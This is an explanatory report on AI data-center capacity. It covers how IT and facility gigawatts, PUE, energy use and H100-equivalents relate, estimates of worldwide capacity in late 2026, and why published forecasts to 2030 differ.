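# How Fast AI Data-Center Capacity Can Grow

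## What does a gigawatt of AI capacity mean?

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train AI systems and run them for users. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars each, and AI companies want many more of them within a few years. Builders, utilities and analysts usually give a data center's size in electric power. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion, enough for about a million American homes. Power is a convenient measure because every machine on the site needs it, and because an owner can replace the chips after about five years and keep the same substation, wiring and cooling plant.

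"A gigawatt" can refer to the computers alone or the whole site, to the maximum power the equipment could draw or the power it actually draws, and to a campus in operation or one still planned. As a result, of two accurate figures for the same site, one can be several times the other.

### The computers and the whole site

IT capacity is the power that a data center can supply to its computing equipment, meaning servers, storage and network switches. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, call it critical IT power and leave out whatever the site spends on cooling or loses in its own wiring. Facility power includes those overheads, so it is the most that the whole site can draw. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio between them:

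facility power = IT capacity × PUE

The research institute Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* uses a default ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the few companies, such as Google and Amazon, that run data centers on the largest scale) and 1.4 for everyone else.

Stargate Abilene is a Texas site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put its IT capacity at 824 MW. The whole site could then draw 989 MW at a ratio of 1.2, or 1,154 MW at 1.4. A developer with 1,000 MW of facility power would have 833 MW for computers at 1.2 and 714 MW at 1.4. The higher ratio fits Abilene better, since an earlier Epoch AI record of the site pairs 206 MW of IT capacity with 288 MW of facility power. The developer, Crusoe, planned a 1.2 GW campus, which fits the facility figure of 1,154 MW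 rather than the IT figure of 824 MW.

PUE comes in two versions. Ordinary PUE divides the energy a site uses over a year by the energy its computers use. The conversion above needs what Epoch AI calls peak PUE, which divides the site's maximum power by the computers' maximum power. Peak PUE tends to be somewhat higher because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days. Google's ordinary PUE averaged 1.09 in 2025, but an engineer who sized a site's power supply with that number could provide too little power for those days. Patel and colleagues criticize PUE for a different reason. Because it counts the fans inside a server as computing equipment, removing them saves power but can make a site's PUE worse.

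Every price per gigawatt also depends on whether the gigawatt measures IT capacity or facility power. Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, but typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The error from confusing the two can be as large as the error in estimating a site's capacity. Epoch AI's estimate of a site's IT capacity falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

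### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

A gigawatt is a rate of use, while energy statistics count amounts. A year has 8,760 hours, so a load of one gigawatt that never paused would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Real sites do pause. Epoch AI puts the average draw of AI data centers at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. For Abilene, with 1,154 MW of facility power and 70% average use:

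1.154 GW × 0.70 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7,080 gigawatt-hours, or 7.1 TWh a year

That is an average of about 810 MW, close to the electricity use of the city of San Diego.

Patel and colleagues do the same calculation for a cluster of 20,480 H100s, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI in 2024. Each needs 1,389 watts, including its share of the surrounding processors, memory, storage and switches, so the cluster requires 28.4 MW of IT capacity. At 80% use, the equipment draws 22.8 MW on average, and a PUE of 1.25 raises the average draw from the grid to 28.4 MW. This matches the IT capacity only because the two factors happen to cancel, and the two figures would differ in almost any other data center.

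Estimating capacity from energy use is less reliable. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) expect US data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 74 GW. They assume that data centers use half of the grid connection they request, which gives 148 GW of connections. Assuming 70% instead would give 106 GW, and they acknowledge that the true percentage is not well documented. A requested connection also includes spare margin on top of facility power, and operators fill their buildings with servers gradually, as the International Energy Agency notes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

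Energy use can rise with no new capacity. In one scenario from Smith and colleagues, the servers that answer users' requests run at heavier loads and use more power when idle. Electricity use in 2030 rises to 782 TWh, but the required connections stay at 148 GW.

### From gigawatts to chips

Only part of a site's power reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI breaks down the rest for recent Nvidia systems at peak operation. If a chip draws 1,000 watts, the other parts of its server raise the total to 1,530 watts, and switches and management computers outside the server raise it to about 1,740. Cooling and electrical losses, at a PUE of 1.4, bring the site's total to about 2,440 watts per chip. A gigawatt of IT capacity therefore supports about 573,000 such chips, and a gigawatt of facility power supports about 410,000.

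Chips differ too much for a plain count to be useful, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak computing performance of one H100. Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of all the chips at a site, in operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and divides by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15. Abilene, with about a million H100e, could in theory perform 2 × 10^21 of these operations per second.

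| Site | IT capacity (MW) | H100e | H100e per GW of IT capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 cluster in the 2024 example | 28.4 | 20,480 | 0.72 million |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1.18 million |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 0.79 million |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1.24 million |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 1.14 million |
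| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1.21 million |

The top row uses figures from Patel and colleagues, and the others use Epoch AI's estimates from late November 2026. Abilene has about 70% more computing performance per gigawatt than a site full of H100s would. Ostrovsky points out in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that newer chips generally perform more operations per watt. A gigawatt of capacity that opens later therefore usually provides more computing performance, and total performance grows faster than total power. The type of chip also matters. New Carlisle, for example, has more power than Abilene but less computing performance.

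For most sites, the ratio in the last column largely restates an assumption about which chips are inside, because Epoch AI does not know the hardware. Its researchers infer the chip type from what the owner bought about a quarter earlier, then infer the number of chips from the site's power.

### Which gigawatts are in the total

Total installed capacity is everything in service on a given date, while annual additions are what enters service in one year. Smith and colleagues' 148 GW for 2030 is a total, and reaching it requires adding an average of 17.4 GW a year from 2024. In *US Grid Constraints*, another SemiAnalysis article, Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) describe a US buildout going from "+21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". The 84 GW has to be an annual figure, because they also expect the market for on-site generating equipment at data centers to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. Both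 forecasts cover additions to US data centers of every kind, so the forecasters really do disagree, and converting units would not reconcile their figures.

If capacity doubles every year, from 10 GW to 20 to 40, then annual additions must also double, from 10 GW to 20. If the industry added a steady 10 GW a year, capacity would keep growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Totals also differ in which data centers they include. The IEA's total covers all data centers worldwide, which used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year. Consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50%, so applying the overall growth rate to AI would badly underestimate AI's growth.

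World and US figures are hard to separate. Smith and colleagues study the United States, but their source for shipments of custom AI chips, such as Google's, gives only world totals. Their main estimate assigns all of these chips to the United States, although Google rents out some of its chips in Asia and Europe.

### From bare land to a running site

A project begins when a developer buys or leases land, often years before any computer runs there. Many developers announce their project at this point, though the full path to delivery can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026). Such announcements are easy to make, so counts of "planned" data centers vary. Slow Boring compared maps from Pew and the Manhattan Institute that disagree partly because the two organizations define "planned" differently.

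Next the developer needs power, through an agreement with a utility, on-site generators, or both. Abilene's developers chose to start with on-site gas turbines and add a larger grid connection later. At about the same time, the developer needs permits, including air permits for turbines and backup diesel generators. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past the riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a defined power source and approved permits. They also look for orders of equipment with long lead times, because these orders require deposits.

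Then crews clear the land. SynMax, a company that monitors energy projects, starts counting at this stage. Epoch AI also lists a planned site only once construction has started, and only if it has a good chance of being completed. As the buildings go up, analysts can infer their design capacity from the number and size of the cooling units outside.

A data center is energized when its substation and transformers can deliver power. Chip installation, networking and testing overlap with this step or follow it. When better evidence is lacking, Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Some companies call a data center "operational" when it first draws power, and others when a cluster of chips comes online. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* separates "energized" from "live IT load"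 and checks live IT load against chip shipments.

A large campus goes through all this building by building. In Epoch AI's record for March 24, 2026, Abilene had two buildings in operation, with 206 MW of IT capacity. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete but were not fully running, and building 6 still had no chillers. An analyst that day could have listed the campus at 206 MW in service, about 400 MW in buildings that looked finished, or the developer's planned 1.2 GW. By November the site had reached 824 MW of IT capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported times of 1 to 3.6 years, some of them projected, from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power among the large sites that Epoch AI tracked in late 2025.

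### Forecasts, ceilings and the binding limit

A forecast is an estimate of what companies will probably build. A ceiling is the most they could build in a year under some limit. The 21 GW for 2026 is a forecast, and SynMax provides a ceiling to compare it with. Its analysts had found just under 35 GW of projects with cleared land since April 2025, and they argued that all the capacity due from 2025 through 2027 could not exceed that total. This ceiling is a useful check but not a strict one. Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days, so a project with no cleared land today could still open within a year.

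A data center needs chips, power, electrical equipment, builders and money. Each limits how much capacity companies can add in a year, and the lowest limit caps the total. Suppose, as a made-up example, that there were enough chips for 30 GW in a year, enough power for 20 GW and enough construction crews for 25 GW. Companies could then add at most 20 GW, and power would be the binding limit. A new chip factory would not raise that total. Another 10 GW of power would raise it by only 5 GW, because crews could build only 25 GW. If customers wanted only 15 GW, demand would be the limit instead.

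Oracle met this problem at a planned Stargate campus in New Mexico, which Knuhtsen and colleagues followed through public filings. The site was to run on its own gas turbines, but the turbines could not get air permits in time, so Oracle switched to fuel cells, which emit far less. All the gas still had to arrive through one new pipeline, and federal regulators had opened a full review of its route. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power to 2029.

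The scarcest input limits capacity only if other inputs cannot replace it. A data center needs both chips and electricity, but its electricity can come from the grid or from on-site generators, so those two supplies have to be added together before the total is compared with the supply of chips.

All the ceilings also have to be in the same unit. Suppose the grid and on-site generators together could serve 26 GW of new facility power in the United States in a year. At a PUE of 1.3, that is 20 GW of IT capacity. Chip factories serve the whole world, so a chip ceiling of 25 GW of IT capacity would equal the American power ceiling if 80% of the chips went to the United States, and would be higher or lower if the share were larger or smaller.

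## How fast is AI capacity growing now?

Epoch AI estimates that the facilities needed to run all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 GW of electric power if every chip ran at full power at once. That is close to the peak demand of New York State (31 GW) and well above that of the Netherlands (19 GW).

### From chip sales to gigawatts

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. They rarely publish exact sales, so the researchers behind Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimate how many of each type they sold per quarter from revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. The researchers multiply each number by the chip's thermal design power, which is roughly the most power it can draw for a sustained period (700 watts for an H100). For all chips sold through 2025, the sum is about 12 GW. Servers, networking, cooling and electrical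 losses need power too, and Epoch AI multiplies by 2.5 to include them:

12 GW × 2.5 = 30 GW

The 2.5 ratio comes from a data center that uses one particular Nvidia system, and the ratio differs at other sites. Epoch AI's ratios for individual sites give 1.74 × 1.4 = 2.44 for most owners but only 1.74 × 1.2 = 2.09 for hyperscalers. If hyperscalers owned every chip, the world total would be 25 GW. They own a large share, so 30 GW may be somewhat high. Excluding cooling and electrical losses, the same chips need about 21 GW of IT capacity.

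The chip counts are also uncertain. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the estimate. Nvidia's numbers are the most reliable, because the company has disclosed total shipments of its main chips, and Amazon's are the least reliable. For the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI had to extrapolate sales by Nvidia, Google and AMD from earlier growth.

They also still count chips that owners have retired, which makes the total too high, and leave out small manufacturers such as Cerebras and Groq, which makes it too low. Neither error matters much. The world's stock of AI computing performance tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old.

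### Chips sold and chips in service

A chip counts as sold once the manufacturer delivers it, but its owner still has to install it in a building with power and cooling. By the end of 2025, cumulative sales had reached about 20 million H100e. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to service, about 16 million H100e were running at that date, the total sold by the end of September. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were running.

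Epoch AI doesn't know the true delay between Nvidia recording a sale and the hardware entering service. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. But the full delay can be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia may record a sale when it supplies a server manufacturer, before a company like CoreWeave receives anything.

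A delay of a few months matters this much only because the total grows so fast. A total that triples every year was 76% (3^(−1/4)) of its current size three months ago and 58% six months ago. For a current total of 20 million, that is about 15 million and 12 million, close to the estimates from actual sales. If the total grew by 10% a year, a six-month delay would remove only about 5%.

The same correction applies to power. If 60–80% of the 30 GW was in service at the end of 2025, the world had 18–24 GW running. The true figure would be slightly higher, because older chips use more power for the same performance and were more likely to be installed already. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, includes a forecast of about 21 GW for 2025, up from 4.3 GW in 2023.

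As long as the delay between selling chips and putting them into service stays the same, working capacity grows at the same rate as sales, only later. If chips began to wait longer for buildings or power, sales would overstate the growth of working capacity.

### How fast computing performance grows

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing performance had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, it doubles every seven months (ln 2 ÷ ln 3.3 = 0.58 years). *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for the yearly growth factor, or a doubling every six to eight months.

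Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the estimate describes total capacity, but the trend behind it is based on the amount sold each quarter. When growth is steady, this makes little difference because annual additions and the total grow by the same factor. But when the growth of additions slows, the total keeps growing at its old pace for a while. In 2025, total capacity tripled, while the capacity added was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024.

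Growth has slowed since 2023. Sales of computing performance grew roughly sixfold that year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a surge in demand and while Nvidia was selling its new H100. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. An older Epoch AI estimate, for Nvidia chips alone, found that total performance had grown 2.3 times a year since 2019. 2023 therefore looks like an exception, since the current rate is close to the rate before the boom.

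For a projection that starts now, 2.5 times a year is the better growth rate. Over three years, it multiplies sales by 16, compared with 36 at 3.3 times a year.

The growth rate may still be falling. Epoch AI found some sign of further slowing since 2024, but it was not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Sales can jump when a new chip arrives. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips (TPUs), shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. These chips were also more powerful on average, so the total computing performance shipped doubled, to 2 million H100e.

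All these rates are based on peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which is only a rough guide to useful work. Epoch AI also has an index of how well chips can run AI agents, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit performance grew 2.6-fold.

### More watts, and more from each watt

Newer chips do more with each watt, so growth in performance has two parts, which multiply:

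growth in performance = growth in power × growth in performance per watt

The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Dividing by 1.4 gives the growth in power:

- at the 2022–2025 rate, 3.3 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.4 times a year
- at the rate since 2024, 2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8 times a year

The total power needed by the chips sold each quarter now doubles about every 14 months, while their total computing performance doubles every nine months. Ostrovsky likewise reports that data-center power requirements have roughly doubled every year. If companies bought chips needing the same total power every year, the computing performance of those chips would still rise by 40% a year.

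The 40% annual efficiency gain is a long-run average, and a different rate would change how much of the growth in computing performance comes from efficiency and how much from added power. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year while their power doubled, which implies an annual efficiency gain of 25%. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 GW to 1.9 GW in the two years to the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the growth in its computing performance at about 17 times, which implies an efficiency gain of roughly 33% a year.

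Efficiency improves in steps, as buyers move from one chip to the next. The table uses Epoch AI's data on chip power and performance, and counts only the power the chip itself draws.

| Chip | Designer | Power (watts) | H100e per chip | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 400 | 0.32 | 1,270 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 700 | 1.00 | 700 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 225 | 0.20 | 1,130 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 380 | 0.93 | 410 |
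| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 400 | 0.35 | 1,130 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 700 | 0.77 | 910 |

An H100 draws 75% more power than an A100 but has more than three times the performance. A site that replaced A100s with H100s would get about 1.8 times as much computing from the same power. The world average improves more gradually because old chips stay in use alongside new ones. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips totaled 12 GW and 20 million H100e, or about 600 watts per H100e, which is only a little less than an H100 draws.

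### Finding the buildings

Sales figures do not show where the chips are, so Epoch AI's researchers search satellite images for data centers, using leads from news reports, company announcements and other databases. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they spotted newly cleared land there and confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

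Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling plant indicates how much power the computers can use. The researchers built a model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, size, and the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW.

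Few sites can be checked this cleanly. For Stargate Abilene, the researchers had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building, far too much for its size.

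The database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the H100e that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the database had 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing performance. By December 3, 2026, it had about 99 sites and an estimated 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The share rose only two percentage points between September and December, partly because the world total was growing too.

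Much of the missing capacity is probably in data centers that are older, smaller or harder to recognize. Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and many data centers below 100 MW get no press coverage. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, so it probably misses capacity elsewhere, notably in China. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production that about 10% of the AI computing performance sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on AI clusters to compare countries, and they treat its figures for China as lower bounds because so little information is public.

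Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one Chinese site in the database. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 MW of IT capacity and 81,000 H100e. That is about 0.48 million H100e per gigawatt, compared with 1.18 million at Colossus 2 in Memphis, so comparing capacity in gigawatts would overstate China's relative computing performance.

These gaps affect national shares more than the world total, because the sales figures include Huawei's chips and Nvidia's sales to China. Smuggled chips also affect national shares, though Nvidia's worldwide sales would still include them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves them out of its estimates for China. It cites research estimating that over 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, too few to close the gap with American companies.

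### An estimate for late 2026

Ostrovsky wrote in July 2026 that AI used "tens of gigawatts" worldwide and again compared it with New York State. The site database allows a more specific estimate. In late November its 99 sites had 15.7 GW of IT capacity and 20.4 GW of facility power, according to Epoch AI. If they made up 46% of the world's capacity, the total was:

20.4 GW ÷ 0.46 ≈ 44 GW of facility power

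The interval for coverage gives a range of 26 to 68 GW. The central figure may be too low, because 46% is the database's share of computing performance rather than power. The database has a disproportionate number of newer sites, whose chips are more efficient than average, so it probably covers less than 46% of the power.

Projecting growth from the end of 2025 gives a similar result. Performance grew 2.6-fold in a year, which at 40% better efficiency means power grew about 1.9-fold. At that rate, the 30 GW of chips sold would grow to about 56 GW by the end of 2026, of which 41 to 48 GW would be in service after a delay of one or two quarters. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI also uses its chip sales data to estimate the 46%, so an error in that data would move both results in the same direction.

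## How are forecasts made, and why do they disagree?

Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. The SemiAnalysis article *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that companies will add more than 50 GW of data-center capacity worldwide in 2027, while the investor Brad Gerstner expects about 25 GW. Published forecasts of total US capacity in 2030 include 118, 148 and 183 GW. Analysts make such forecasts by tracking sites, counting chips, modeling electricity demand or extending a trend, and many combine these methods.

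### Tracking each site

Some analysts forecast capacity by listing every data center that companies are planning or building. They estimate each site's design capacity and use the progress of the work to estimate when it will open. They then allow for delays and add up the capacity due each year. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 5,000 sites this way, using property records, permits, power-use data, public-records requests and satellite images.

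Goldman Sachs starts from the schedules of Aterio, a data firm, and applies an explicit discount for delays. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), about 72% of data centers due within a year have historically opened on time. Goldman's analysts assume that roughly 60% of the capacity due in the next year will open on time, and 50% of the capacity due over the next two years. They report that the United States added 6.4 GW in 2024 and 8.5 GW in 2025, and give 13.6 GW for 2026 and 36.3 GW for 2027.

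The last two figures, 13.6 GW for 2026 and 36.3 GW for 2027, probably already include Goldman's discount, although the American Public Power Association calls them "scheduled". Goldman counts 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter of 2026 and expects another 11.5 GW in the rest of the year after its discount, for a total of 13.7 GW. The 2027 figure is also consistent with Goldman's forecast of roughly 95 GW of capacity at the end of that year. Goldman puts demand in 2025 at 31 GW and assumes that data centers draw 70% of their capacity, so capacity was about 44 GW, and adding 13.6 and 36.3 GW gives 94 GW. If 36.3 GW were the figure before the discount, Goldman would expect only 18–22 GW to open in 2027.

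Site tracking overestimates capacity when analysts trust announcements. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large users, nearly five times the state's record peak demand, and Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of data-center demand there to be phantom. Developers often apply in several regions and build only on the best site, so one data center can appear in several queues. Analysts can also count capacity too early. The developer Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus in Texas with only 50 MW due in 2026, but some trackers list the full 1.2 GW for that year.

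Trackers can also miss real projects. Sightline Climate, a research firm, expected about 12 GW in the United States in 2026 and found only 5 GW of it under construction, but Knuhtsen and colleagues counted more than that at the top two hyperscalers alone. For later years, everyone misses projects. A typical data center takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has permits, so many that will open in 2030 have not been planned yet.

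*Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 GW of US capacity in 2030, 52% more than BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, had forecast seven months earlier. The firm raised its forecast mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects. The forecast also depends on how long those projects will take. By BloombergNEF's count, hyperscalers need 5.3 years from first plans to opening, and other developers need 8.4. Most of that difference comes before construction, which takes 2.3 years for hyperscalers and 2.7 for the rest. A forecaster who believes that developers can now shorten the stage before construction will move a lot of capacity from the 2030s into the 2020s.

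### Counting chips

The second method converts expected chip sales to gigawatts, as Epoch AI does with past sales, and assigns a share of the total to each country. BloombergNEF did this for an alternative scenario, using a sales outlook from Bloomberg Intelligence. In that scenario, chip sales are the only limit on construction, and companies add up to 325 GW worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the United States.

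BloombergNEF's main forecast for the United States over the same period is about 144 GW, 63 GW less than the chip scenario, and the firm attributes the gap to energy constraints. The true gap would be larger, because the chip scenario leaves out non-AI servers. But the gap could close without extra construction if owners use many of the new chips to replace old ones, or if buyers put more chips outside the United States or buy fewer than Bloomberg Intelligence expects.

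Forecasts can also err on timing, because chips may be made before sites are ready to run them. *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports an August 2026 post in which Musk wrote that, by a "consensus estimate", owners won't be able to turn on about 15 GW of the AI chips made in 2027 before the year ends. He cited transformers, wiring and cooling as reasons but didn't say whose consensus it was. If the estimate is right, a forecast for 2027 based on chips would be about 15 GW higher than one based on sites, even if both counts were perfect.

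BloombergNEF bases its chip scenario on how many chips Bloomberg Intelligence expects companies to sell, which may be fewer than factories could make. BloombergNEF calls the scenario an upper bound, which holds only if the sales outlook is right. Spread over ten years, 325 GW is about 32 GW a year. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects more than that in 2027 and 2028. In an August 2026 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he forecast additions of about 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028, with an upper bound of 80 GW for 2028.

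### Modeling electricity demand

Utilities and governments mostly want to know how much electricity data centers will use. One way to estimate this is to multiply the expected number of servers by their average power draw and add cooling, as Smith and colleagues did for the United States. Goldman uses a shorter method and multiplies capacity by an assumed rate of use:

95 GW × 0.70 ≈ 66 GW of demand in 2027

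Converting a demand forecast into capacity means dividing by the percentage of capacity that data centers draw on average, which is uncertain. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA, in its November 2026 outlook, expects data centers' demand to double by 2030 and counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. Doubling the 2025 figure of 485 TWh adds an average draw of 55 GW. That takes 79 GW of new capacity, or 16 GW a year, if data centers draw 70% of their capacity on average, and 111 GW, or 22 GW a year, if they draw 50%.

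Demand forecasts also differ in which electricity they count. 451 Research, part of S&P Global, estimates that the grid power utilities supply to US data centers, including those that mine cryptocurrency, was 64.4 GW in 2025 and forecasts 183.2 GW for 2030 (S&P Global, 2026). Counting only grid power omits more of the electricity data centers use as they generate more of their own. Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generators to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028.

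Even a single research group may give a wide range. The Electric Power Research Institute expects data centers to use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030, according to Quartz (2026).

### Extending a trend

The simplest method assumes that recent growth will continue. Epoch AI's data imply that working AI data centers will add 23 or 24 GW of facility power in 2026. If additions keep growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, like the power needed by newly sold chips, they would be:

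- 2027: 23.5 × 1.8 ≈ 42 GW
- 2028: 42 × 1.8 ≈ 76 GW
- 2030: 76 × 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 250 GW

An analyst can extrapolate growth without knowing about a single building site, and the result includes projects that nobody has announced. The method is reasonable for a year or two ahead but close to useless for 2030, because the calculation puts no limit on growth and small errors in the growth rate compound. The 2030 figure implies that the world will add twice as much capacity in one year as BloombergNEF expects the whole United States to have by then. Raising the growth factor from 1.6 to 2.0 increases the 2030 addition from about 150 GW to about 380 GW.

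Patel expects growth to slow from 67% in 2027 to 40% in 2028, but from a higher starting level than the trend. Patel's figures for 2026 to 2028 are 30, 50 and 70 GW, while the trend gives 18, 33 and 58 GW of IT capacity at a PUE of 1.3. Some of that difference may come from data centers that do not run AI.

### The forecasts in common terms

SemiAnalysis' 84 GW is the smallest of the US estimates for 2030, but it covers only capacity added that year, while the estimates of 118 and 183 GW are totals. If annual additions grow by the same percentage every year from 21 GW in 2026, they would be 21, 30, 42, 59 and 84 GW. Together they would add 236 GW in five years, twice BloombergNEF's 2030 total of 118 GW.

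SemiAnalysis' totals cover more than AI. In 2024, SemiAnalysis estimated that the world's data centers had 49 GW of critical IT power in 2023 and would have 96 GW by 2026, with AI using only part of it. The October 2026 article compares the 50 GW expected in 2027 with everything the global data-center market had built through 2024, which makes sense only if both figures cover all data centers. The distinction matters less for new capacity, because most of it is for AI. Patel's 30 GW for 2026 seems to be mainly AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each grow from about 2 GW to nearly 6 GW during the year. Together they add about 8 GW, or 27% of the 30 GW, which is close to Patel's estimate that they account for about 30% of added computing capacity.

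Morgan Stanley's forecast covers only hyperscalers and neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI computers). TMTPost's *大摩：2027年超大规模及新兴云厂商数据中心新增算力将同比激增48%* reports that the bank expects the two groups to add 32 GW in 2027, up 48% from 2026, and 39 GW in 2028.

The table converts the main forecasts to average additions per year, assuming 70% average use for the IEA forecast and the steady growth described above for SemiAnalysis' US forecast.

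| Forecast | What it counts | Published figure | Average additions (GW a year) | Yearly growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, November 2026 | World, electricity use | Doubles from 2025 to 2030 | 16 | 15% |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | US, installed capacity | 118 GW in 2030 | 14 | 20% |
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | US, requested grid connections | 148 GW in 2030 | 17 | 23% |
| 451 Research, April 2026 | US, grid power, with crypto mining | 183 GW in 2030 | 24 | 23% |
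| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | US, installed capacity | 95 GW at the end of 2027 | 25 | 46% |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | US, annual additions | 21 GW in 2026, 84 GW in 2030 | 47 | 45% |
| Morgan Stanley, October 2026 | World, hyperscalers and neoclouds | 32 GW in 2027, 39 GW in 2028 | 36 | – |
| SemiAnalysis, August 2026 | World, annual additions | 30, 50 and 70 GW in 2026–2028 | 50 | – |

BloombergNEF expects hyperscalers' US capacity to triple to 57 GW by 2035 and everyone else's to nearly quintuple to 138 GW, which implies a starting point of about 47 GW in 2025. The table uses Goldman's 44 GW as the starting point for SemiAnalysis's growth rate.

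BloombergNEF, Smith and colleagues, and 451 Research forecast totals of 118 to 183 GW for 2030, yet all three expect growth of 20–23% a year. Most of the spread therefore comes from differences in what they measure. 451 Research's total for 2025 was already 64 GW, against BloombergNEF's 47 GW. Smith and colleagues' forecast can be expressed as either 148 GW of connections or 74 GW of average draw. The choice between IT capacity and facility power could explain more of the spread. If BloombergNEF's 118 GW is IT capacity, it equals 153 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.3.

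Whether a forecast counts only AI capacity makes a similar difference. Quartz cites a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of AI capacity by 2030. This appears to be part of a world total of 219 GW that Aigazine reports, with the other 64 GW going to ordinary computing.

Forecasts disagree partly because they were made at different times. In June 2025, 451 Research expected US demand to reach 117 GW in 2030. It later raised that to 134 GW, and in April 2026 to 183 GW. The IEA's projection for 2030 has changed much less. It was originally 945 TWh, and the newer projection, that demand will double from 2025, works out to 970 TWh.

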